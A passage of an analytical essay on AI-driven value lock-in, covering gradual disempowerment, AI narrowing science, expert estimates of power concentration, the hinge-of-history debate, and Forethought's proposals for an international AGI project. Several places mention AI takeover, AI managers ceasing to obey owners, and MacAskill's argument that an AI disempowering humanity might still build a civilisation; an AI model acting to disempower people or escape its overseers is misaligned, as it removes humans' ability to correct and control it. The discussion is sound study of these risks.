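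This is a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the natural result of present trends. It is weaker against the claim that the result would be irreversible, because the side that automated fastest might win the conflict. Opposition would also work best early, while employers and governments still needed people. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect opposition, but they do not settle whether it would come in time.

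A simpler reply is that people would still own the machines and elect the government. Norway has received large oil revenues since the 1970s and has remained a democracy, so a state with another source of income doesn't have to abandon its citizens. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs people to staff its hospitals and army.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably on capital income or public payments. They are more concerned about who makes the decisions, since owners don't always make them. For example, someone whose pension fund holds shares in two thousand companies doesn't direct any of them. Even so, people's loss of influence would become irreversible only if AI managers stopped obeying owners and officials, or if following their instructions would ruin those same owners and officials.

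### AI as a brake on discovery

AI could also narrow progress while speeding it up. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to gradient descent, the method of repeated small improvements that engineers use to train AI models. He imagines giving each scientific framework f a cost C(f), which is higher if the framework predicts less, makes calculations harder or obscures how nature works. Scientists then move from one framework to the next by

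fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − η∇C(fₜ)

where ∇C points in the direction in which cost rises fastest, and η represents how quickly scientists absorb changes. They stop when no small change helps, even if a very different framework would be better. Researchers are reluctant to leave a framework they spent years learning, and reviewers and funders trained in it tend to reward others who use it. Wars and political rivalry have also directed money and talent towards particular methods.

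Mabrok's most detailed example is the flow of fluids. The standard equations treat a fluid as continuous, although it consists of molecules, and he suggests that this choice may be part of why turbulence is so hard to analyse. But he also describes methods that simulate separate particles on a grid and often handle complex flows more naturally, which suggests that the standard approach has not prevented people from developing alternatives. His claim that much better frameworks exist is plausible but very hard to test, because nobody can calculate how much is lost by not having a framework that nobody has thought of.

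According to Mabrok, AI could explore neglected frameworks, but it could also amplify lock-in. This might happen, for example, if developers, who already train models on existing papers, also rewarded them for results that today's reviewers would accept. AI could then improve established methods so quickly that new ones never had time to catch up.

Some evidence suggests that AI can depart from human habits when the goal is explicit. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the well-known recursive method from 1969. It could depart from what mathematicians had tried because a computer could check every candidate. But a new scientific framework often changes what counts as a good answer, and in those cases no ready-made test exists.

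If AI did trap science in this way, the result could look like technological maturity, because breakthroughs would become rare in both cases. To tell the two apart, funders could support some groups working without AI, or with models trained on different literature. If those groups kept making major discoveries that everyone else had missed, researchers would know that the usual methods, not the limits of nature, had caused the slowdown.

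### Why a large share need not be permanent

The figures from 2026 are mainly relevant to the end of human-led progress as a forecast about who does the work, and they cover only AI companies. The evidence about who sets the aims is mostly what the companies say about themselves. The evidence about whether people can stop the work comes from voluntary pauses, which can't show what would happen if the people in charge refused to stop.

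Even a large share of work done by AI agents can also disappear as fast as it arrived. If OpenAI switched off its agents tomorrow, their share would fall to zero, and its researchers could continue more slowly, since most of them presumably remember working without agents. That would become harder as they retired. If careers last 35 years, retirements are evenly spread and no newcomer learns to work without AI, half of the people who can work without it will have retired after about 17 years and all of them after 35. They would probably lose the skill sooner from lack of practice.

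Laboratories could measure this loss directly by running one project without AI for a month each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators by simulating a power cut. If the work took ten times as long, going back would be expensive but possible. If nobody could finish it, the laboratory would have lost the ability to do that work without AI, whatever share of it AI had been doing.

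## Expert estimates and what they rest on

A few people have estimated the probability of lock-in by judgement, since it can't be calculated from AI companies' figures. They estimated the probability of different events, so averaging their answers would make little sense.

In a 2008 chapter on totalitarianism, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if only one country was left. These numbers imply that he put the chance of a single world state at no more than 20%, because 25% of anything higher would exceed 5%. He thought nearly all the risk depended on countries disappearing. Someone who shared his reasoning but expected AI to let one country absorb the rest should therefore put the risk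 well above 5%.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, gives a higher figure for a different event. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy pulls ahead of democracies in AI, or a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders, apparently without a head of government behind them, account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government could see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them.

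The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment. The overall chance is 23% multiplied by the chance that both conditions hold. If superintelligence were 80% likely this century, and alignment then had a 60% chance of being solved (both numbers are invented), the overall chance would be about 11%. The 23% also isn't the probability that values will stop changing. It includes futures in which twenty people take control and later share their power, but excludes a permanent order run by two hundred people.

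The second condition sets aside AI takeover, which other experts fear most. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will do better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it coming from misaligned superintelligence. His total includes both extinction and permanent dystopia, so it can't serve as an estimate of either. Finnveden and colleagues gave a probability of at least 20% for a society stable over a trillion years, but this concerns only whether such a society is feasible.

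### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates a change in variance rather than a probability. In his Forethought essay, he says the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering people.

Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, at even odds. The average is 50, each outcome is 50 away from it, and the variance is 50², or 2,500. Now suppose that some event this century will move the chance of the good future to either 80% or 20%, each equally likely. Whichever way it goes, the remaining variance is

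0.8 × 0.2 × 100² = 1,600

The event reduces the variance by 900, or 36% of the original. A reduction of this size can still leave much uncertain, since the bad future has a one-in-five chance even after good news. But it is large compared with the contest between two hegemons, in which the winner moved the chance of a good future from 50% to 60% or 40%. That contest would remove only 4% of the variance.

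MacAskill's figure doesn't distinguish between a small chance of complete lock-in and a large chance of partial lock-in. If there were a one-in-three chance that this century settled everything and a two-in-three chance that it settled nothing, the expected fall would also be a third.

It also depends on how one values the outcomes. If the example also includes a 1% chance of a magnificent future worth 10,000, and the two ordinary futures share the other 99% equally, the variance rises to about 980,000, nearly all of it due to the magnificent future. An event that settled which ordinary future would occur, without changing the 1%, would now remove only 0.25% of the variance. MacAskill believes that the futures people might choose differ dramatically in value. If he is right, the variance can fall by a third only if this century greatly changes the odds of the very best or very worst futures.

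He supports the estimate with a chain of events, but gives numbers for only some of the links. When he wrote the essay, in August 2025, the forecast on Metaculus was a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would lead to explosive technological and industrial growth. In a summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. He calls the later links, such as a lasting concentration of power, "fairly likely" or "reasonably likely". If AGI had a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 60% chance of then causing explosive growth, and the whole fall in variance came through such growth, the worlds where it happened would have to lose about 62% of their variance on average. That strong claim depends on the links he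 gives no numbers for.

### The hinge of history

MacAskill had earlier argued against a similar claim. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history", meaning that the next few centuries would be the most dangerous and decisive. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) restates this as the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He measures influence by how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. One reason to believe the claim would be that values are about to be locked in, and another would be that the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will later fall.

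MacAskill's main objection concerned the prior, the probability to assign before looking at the evidence. He treated each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. A random person in Scotland has a chance of 100 in 5.4 million of being among its 100 funniest people. By the same rule, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, our chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 1 in 10, we would need evidence about 10 million times as likely if we are among them as if we are not. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance typically gives a factor of about 3. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about AI could be millions of times stronger as evidence.

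He had made the argument in terms of centuries in a 2019 blog post, which Mogensen quotes in his reply, *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, the expected number of future centuries is at least a million. The prior probability that this century is the most influential is then one in a million, so the evidence must favour that claim by about a million to one to reach even odds.

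People should also suspect their own reasoning when it leads to a belief this flattering. In the third century BCE, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to unify the country because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Suppose that everyone living at the real hinge recognises it, and that one careful thinker in a thousand wrongly concludes that their own century is the hinge. If the prior probability of a century being the hinge is one in a million, a thinker who reaches this conclusion has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

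#### Is the prior too low?

Mogensen objects that the calculation averages in the wrong order. If N is the number of centuries to come, the prior should be the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that it is the first of a million. The average number of centuries is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of about 1 in 900,000. But if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one left, so the correct prior is just over 10%. Counting people instead of centuries, Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance of this generation being the last raises MacAskill's lowest prior by at least thirteen orders of magnitude. He adds that MacAskill's wording assumes a vast future, whereas Parfit thought the present decisive partly because the future might not be vast.

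The mathematics is right, but it supports forecasts of extinction much more than forecasts of lock-in. Almost all of the 10% comes from the case in which no later centuries exist. If civilisation lasts a million centuries, this century's share is still one in a million, and forecasts of lasting value lock-in are about those long futures.

Ord proposed a different prior, which suits lock-in better. He would treat the hinge as an event that happens at some unknown rate, and start from a Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent near-ignorance about a rate. If n centuries have passed without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

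0.5 / (n + 1)

The probability is about 1 in 200 if we count 100 centuries, roughly the time since farming began, and about 1 in 4,000 if we count 2,000 centuries, roughly the age of our species. MacAskill objects that the answer depends too heavily on where one starts counting. He also says that the method would have placed the most influential people in the past, and that it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" for no good reason.

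Earlier centuries do seem to deserve more weight in forecasts of lock-in, because a lock-in leaves later centuries with less to decide. MacAskill accepts that earlier centuries are more likely to come before any lock-in, but he treats this as a separate discount on the future. That makes sense for deciding when to spend money, but not for forecasting when a lock-in will happen.

He also offers an argument for the hinge claim, based on economic growth. Even 2% annual growth can't last, because after 10,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output. Fast growth must therefore be confined to a small part of history, which is a plausible time for decisive inventions. Anyone who gives this idea a 10% chance of being right should give at least a 10% chance to the most influential time falling within the present 10,000 years or so. Spread evenly over a hundred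 centuries, that is a 1 in 1,000 chance for this century.

| Starting assumption | Prior for this century | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| Jeffreys prior, counting from the origin of our species | 1 in 4,000 | 4,000 to 1 |
| 10% spread over a hundred centuries of fast growth | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Jeffreys prior, counting from the start of farming | 1 in 200 | 200 to 1 |

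Informal arguments would have to be very strong to justify even 200 to 1, but some of the evidence needn't be informal. AGI can be first invented in only one century. If that happens in this century, people alive now will know something that distinguishes it from all the others, however many there are. The prior would then matter much less, and the remaining question would be whether AGI's arrival settles the long-run future. There is no obvious reason to give that a starting probability of one in a million.

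#### Saving for a better moment

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown over time because knowledge has. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches summoned storms and that slavery was natural, and would have done better to leave money to us than to spend it trying to improve the distant future. Our successors may be wiser than we are, and money invested for them at a 5% return would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

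Mogensen finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count other lasting changes in values as spending. Even if the line were clear, the returns to both might have risen together, in which case history would give no reason to wait. Waiting also fails if a lock-in comes before anyone spends the money, so the advice to save depends on a lock-in not being close.

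#### Has MacAskill changed his mind?

The 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the earlier paper. The expected falls in variance over this century and all later ones can't add up to more than the current variance. If this century is expected to remove a third of it, at most two later centuries can be expected to remove as much. MacAskill therefore now ranks this century among the top three of perhaps a million.

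This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the paper is about how much good someone can do with a given sum, and a century could decide a great deal while nobody knew how to influence it. The paper also allows that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. But the Forethought essay argues that people can predictably improve the long-run outcome now, so his view seems to have moved a long way. He could point to rapid progress in AI and to *AGI and Lock-in*, which replaced some of the informal arguments with engineering arguments. Neither shows how large a factor he assigns to the new evidence. Without that, nobody can check whether he has moved too far or started from too low an estimate.

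### How much the numbers can bear

These estimates come from only a few people and aren't independent of one another. MacAskill bases his account of AGI-run institutions on the work of Finnveden and colleagues. Finnveden also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, which came from Forethought, as did MacAskill's essay and the newsletter that carried the 23% estimate. If the estimates share a mistaken assumption, for example about how easily an AI lead turns into military dominance, they will all be wrong in the same direction, so agreement among them adds little evidence that they are right.

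When an estimate depends on a long chain of conditions, small differences in judgement about each one can change the result a lot. If a lock-in requires five steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of lock-in is 59%. At 80% each it is 33%, and at 70% it is 17%. Few people could say with any confidence whether a step they have never seen happen is 70% or 90% likely.

Adding up separate routes can distort an estimate in the other direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they consider its possible causes one by one. Listing ten routes and giving each 2% instead of 1% doubles the total, though hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition. nonplus acknowledges this weakness, describing the ranges as wide and the method as a mix of gut estimates and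 a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can expose inconsistencies between these guesses, but it adds no evidence.

Waiting won't show which forecasts are right either, since nobody alive today will see whether a regime lasts a million years. Even an event observable this century would be a weak test. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 23% chance and another gives it 2%. If it doesn't happen, the result favours the second forecaster by only 0.98 to 0.77, or about 1.3 to 1. It would take roughly ten independent questions like this, all with the same outcome, to favour the second by 10 to 1, and there is only one long-run future.

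### Questions that could be scored

Nearer questions would at least show whose picture of the next few decades is more accurate. Several of the estimates already contain one, or suggest one:

- Will AGI, on Metaculus's definition, exist by 2045?
- Will an intelligence explosion begin by 2035? MacAskill's answer of over one in three needs a definition first, such as outside assessors finding that AI research has become ten times as fast.
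- Will AI capabilities improve much faster by the end of 2028? Christiano expects this within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.
- Will one country earn more than a quarter of world income, or one company more than 1%? According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, none does now.
- Will a developer in an autocracy have the world's most capable model for a full year? This would be an early sign of one of the two largest routes in the 23% estimate.

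The wording would matter. The United States already has close to a quarter of world income at market exchange rates, but its share is much smaller after adjusting for price differences between countries. 1% of a world output of $120 trillion is $1.2 trillion, which a company would reach far sooner in revenue than in profit.

Forecasters could connect such questions to the distant ones by stating conditional probabilities in advance. For example, someone might give a 50% chance of control by a tiny group if one developer is more than a year ahead of all its rivals in 2035, and 10% if none is. If they think such a lead is 30% likely, their overall estimate is 22%. If no developer has that lead in 2035, they would have to lower their estimate to 10% or explain why not. The result would test their forecast of the lead, but the 50% and the 10% would still be judgements about a situation nobody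 has observed.

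## Ethical arguments about what to do if lock-in is possible

If human extinction is the only event whose effects last, longtermists should mostly try to prevent it, because everything else they achieve will fade. But if a constitution or a division of outer space could last just as long, improving the future may matter as much as preventing extinction. If survival is nearly certain, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises the expected value of the future by about 1%, and so does making a surviving civilisation permanently 1% better.

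There may also be more room to improve the future than to make survival more likely. If the risk of extinction is 5%, eliminating it raises the expected value of the future by about 5%. If a surviving civilisation would achieve only a tenth of what it could, helping it achieve two-tenths would double that value. These numbers are invented, and room for improvement doesn't mean that anyone knows how to achieve it.

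### How special is extinction?

MacAskill's argument that extinction is less special than it looks depends on replacements. On the rough odds in his Forethought essay, another species or aliens would take humanity's place about three-quarters of the time. If the replacement is worth q times as much as a human civilisation, extinction destroys a share of the future's value equal to

1 − 0.75q

The loss from extinction is 25% if the replacement is as good as humanity and 62.5% if it is half as good. If the replacement were more than a third better than humanity, extinction would be an improvement. Anyone who defends a figure much higher than 25% has to argue that MacAskill's odds are wrong or that the replacement would be worse than humanity. The second argument requires comparing the long-run quality of civilisations, which sceptics about improving the future say nobody can do.

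MacAskill makes a similar point about AI takeover. An AI system that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation, so anyone who considers takeover bad for the very long run must think the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

His odds that something would replace humanity are the weakest part of the argument. In about four billion years only one species on Earth has developed advanced technology, and nobody has found any aliens. If another species and aliens each had only a 10% chance of replacing humanity, a replacement would appear 19% of the time, and extinction would destroy 81% of the value even if replacements were as good as humanity. Dividing the value of preventing extinction by four also doesn't settle what to do, since the benefits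 of different projects may differ by factors of thousands. The argument shows that extinction isn't in a category of its own, but a well-understood way of preventing it could still be a better use of money than a speculative political reform.

Some priorities would still change. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives more weight to disasters that kill billions but leave survivors, because they could destroy democracies and leave a less trusting and less open-minded culture. Pandemics are far more likely to cause such disasters than extinction. Giving AI good values as well as obedience also becomes more important, in case people lose control of it. An AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing Earth. But MacAskill concedes that engineers who failed badly enough to lose control of an AI would probably have failed to give it good values too.

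### Keeping options open

People who don't know what the best future would be could leave the decision to wiser successors. In *The Precipice*, Ord wants humanity to first reach safety from existential catastrophe, and then to spend a long period, which he calls the Long Reflection, working out what it wants before committing itself. MacAskill, in interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million, before anyone settled the stars. He said that for a civilisation that might last billions of years, this would be like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career.

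Safety of this kind already requires something close to permanence, because the total risk over all future time has to be low, as *What is existential security* explains. The reflection would also need protection from anyone who wanted to stop reflecting and act.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that many small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war and pandemics. People raised in a static world might come to think it ideal, and if a small group could veto ending the reflection, it might never end. This objection is convincing against a ban on all irreversible change but less so against a ban on a few specific acts, such as claiming other star systems, though smaller changes could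 still narrow the future while people debated.

Leaving decisions to our descendants helps only if thoughtful people are in charge. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, points out that such people would avoid most bad futures anyway. The greater danger is that something goes wrong before they gain control, or that they never gain it.

MacAskill has since proposed a more general goal, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection would be one version, though superintelligent help might shorten it. The conditions he suggests include material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, debates in which better arguments win, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

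In a note to the same essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) defines viatopia more strictly. Its expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of an empty one would just qualify. So would a dictatorship certain to produce a future half as good as the best, provided that its being a dictatorship didn't itself count against it. The definition doesn't require a society to keep many futures possible, though MacAskill wants it to.

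In the discussion below MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The essay contains a partial answer, which is that a teenager with no idea what career she wants can still see that a good education would help. This analogy works well for safety and scientific knowledge, which are useful for almost any purpose, but less well for debates in which better arguments win. Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that resolving this might take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy.

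### Making some protections permanent

Keeping every option open would mean keeping slavery and genocide possible. MacAskill accepts that refusing to lock in one's values can seem reckless, since a fascist regime might later take over. A compromise would be to make a few protections permanent, such as a ban on torture or on weapons that could kill everyone, and leave other decisions to later generations.

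The case for a permanent ban is clearest for acts that nobody could undo, such as using a weapon that could kill everyone. A mistaken ban would deny later generations whatever benefit such weapons would have brought, but that is a smaller loss than the extinction that could follow from allowing them. An expiry date would be dangerous, because a one-year lapse in the ban could be long enough for someone to use them.

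Permanent rights are harder to justify because they also fix who has them, and even careful thinkers can get that wrong, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery. A constitution that guaranteed votes only to biological humans could leave trillions of digital beings without a vote. If it gave every digital being a vote and their number doubled each year, one million of them would become eight billion in 13 years and could soon outvote everyone else. A right not to be tortured would have much less effect on who governs. But someone would still have to judge which beings can suffer, and MacAskill himself warns that a commitment to minimal norms could grow into a far more thorough lock-in.

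### Distrusting anyone who wants to steer

Some critics would rather nobody tried to steer the far future. The record of utopias and the psychology of power give them good reason. According to MacAskill, someone who seeks power for good ends may give in to temptation, come to want different things, or discover that they wanted power for themselves all along.

He nevertheless describes an argument for putting one decision-maker in charge. Suppose that the value of the future is the product of five scores, for example for how people treat digital beings and how they divide up space, and that each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If five independent groups each determine one score, the expected product is

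(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

If one decision-maker gets the same score on all five issues, the expected product is 1/6, or about 0.17. The average score is no higher, but the chance of getting everything right is much greater. MacAskill finds this intriguing but wants more research before anyone acts on it, given the terrible record of centralised power. The advantage would disappear if the single decision-maker scored 28% lower on each issue than the separate groups, and one who scored half as well would have an expected product of only about 0.005.

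Distrust is therefore a good reason to spread power widely, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because doing nothing can also allow lock-in. For example, if no government sets rules for space, whoever reaches its resources first may keep them.

### Can openness be locked in?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that society should never permanently settle the question of how to live. This proposal faces MacAskill's lock-in paradox, because a rule that prevents lock-in forever is itself a lasting constraint. For example, a constitution that lets voters change every law except the one that guarantees them a vote locks in the method of making laws.

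Germany's 1949 constitution has a partial version of this rule. It forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but its final article allows the German people to replace the whole constitution by a free decision. Lawyers disagree about whether a replacement could drop the protected principles.

There is good reason to treat abolishing elections differently from other decisions, because voters who do it may never get a chance to reverse it, while those who keep elections can still abolish them later. If each generation had a 1% chance of abolishing elections permanently, elections would have less than a 2% chance of surviving for 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in 1859 that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. One can therefore defend a ban on abolishing elections on the grounds that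 no generation should decide everything for all later ones, without claiming that democracy is always best.

The people who write the ban still decide one thing for all later generations, so they can't claim that it is neutral. They can argue that it rules out far fewer futures than a permanent dictatorship or a permanent moral code would.

Fixing a procedure leaves more undecided than fixing an outcome, but procedures also favour some outcomes. Suppose 40% of voters support party A, 35% support B and 25% support C, and supporters of B and C all prefer each other's party to A. If the party with the most votes wins, A governs, although 60% of voters prefer B to A. A government could also keep holding elections while jailing its opponents or controlling the news. To protect voting properly, a constitution would also have to protect free speech and honest counting, and each protection takes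 another decision away from voters.

Voters cannot choose their first decision procedure democratically without already having one. Thomas Jefferson wanted to limit the power of earlier generations over later ones by letting every constitution and law expire after 19 years, because "The earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill notes that this argument fails if the living generation never dies. He suspects that over long enough periods we should treat a person's later self as a different person, so even immortal founders should not bind themselves forever.

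A constitution could let later people abolish voting, but only through, say, three referendums held 25 years apart. This would stop a temporary majority, but over a million years some majority would probably last long enough. Making voting impossible to abolish would require an enforcer powerful enough to impose other rules too. Anyone who wants permanent openness therefore has to accept either the risk that people will eventually reject it or the risk of creating such an enforcer.

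### Expiry dates for early agreements

MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how COMSAT, a private American company, managed the network for its first 15 years.

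Expiry dates would fail if one member became too strong to bargain with before the renewal. If the agreement lapsed without a deal, that member could wait for it to end. If it continued by default, whoever benefited most could block any change. MacAskill also warns that rivals might spend enormous resources competing for influence as the date approached. Twenty years could be far too long if technology were changing very fast. A limit based on computation would let whoever owned the most computers bring the deadline forward.

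### Limits on claims in space

The Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a company or country that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill therefore suggests delaying large claims in space, for example through rules that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. He also reports Ord's idea that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for science. Such a clause might meet few objections now, while interstellar travel seems remote. But American law already lets citizens and companies own the resources they extract in space.

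These limits would fail if anyone could launch secretly. If 100 organisations were able to send a small self-replicating craft to another star, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the ban would have only a 37% chance of lasting the year. A craft travelling near the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch. An exception for science would also be risky, since a research probe could carry the machinery to build a settlement. The limits could also fail if the country best able to enforce them had the most to gain from breaking them.

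### An international AGI project

MacAskill's most detailed plan is the "Intelsat for AGI" proposed in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the largest AI training runs outside the project, and the resulting monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

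The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

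The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founders' consent. This matters because if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. It could then make every major decision alone, although one of the plan's aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence.

The plan would also fail if the partners lost their bargaining power before the permanent agreement. They have that power now largely because they make equipment that chip factories need, but AGI might help the United States replace them as suppliers. As safeguards, the leaders of all the founding members would have switches to shut down the data centres, and each member would hold part of the encrypted model weights. These safeguards would work only if nobody could disable the switches or copy the weights while the model was running.

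Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project might turn into a world government if progress were fast enough. It therefore recommends a temporary arrangement, but there might be no higher authority to make a temporary world government step down. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies with shareholders around the world, which would be more practical if AGI came soon. Those shareholders would still depend on the host government to respect their shares.

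Under a more modest plan from Forethought, the United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for a month once experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. During the pause, countries would draft treaties on issues such as new weapons and the rights of digital beings. The pause would come too late if the explosion took only days, and the United States might be reluctant to pause if its lead was only a few months. The treaties could also be worthless if the United States soon became powerful enough to ignore them. Forethought says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it doesn't plan to continue most of this work, so others would have to solve these problems.

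### Whose future is it?

A few philosophers, many of whom know each other, are proposing rules for everyone who will ever live. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* warns that AGI governance will fail if only "a small circle of experts and powerful states" designs it. *A Harmful Idea* claims that the effective altruism movement's money and dislike of criticism have made honest debate about longtermism almost impossible. That claim is too strong, since Hanson and Thorstad have published detailed objections, but funding can still influence which questions people spend years studying.

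MacAskill calls his own choice of founding members "unrepresentative and unjust" but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. *AGI and World Government* argues that even a global democracy would leave out most of those affected, because they are future people, animals or digital minds. It also argues that expanding power from one ruler to a hundred million people adds far more moral diversity than expanding it from hundreds of millions to eight billion.

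The argument from feasibility is reasonable, because a fair plan would protect nobody if the United States rejected it. The argument from diversity doesn't address the objection to being excluded, since someone in Nigeria or Brazil can object to having no say even if voters elsewhere share all her opinions. *AGI and World Government* also suggests that a global vote might increase the risk of authoritarian rule, but supporters of democracy object to excluding people because of how they might vote.

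Publishing proposals early gives outsiders time to criticise them, and temporary rules could give excluded people a say later. The Millennium Project uses large online conversations to find out where people agree. These would help, but they only show agreement among those who take part. But consultation doesn't give anyone the power to change the rules. Under the draft treaty, amendments need two-thirds of the votes, and the 10% of equity set aside for all countries in good standing would be far too little to pass one.
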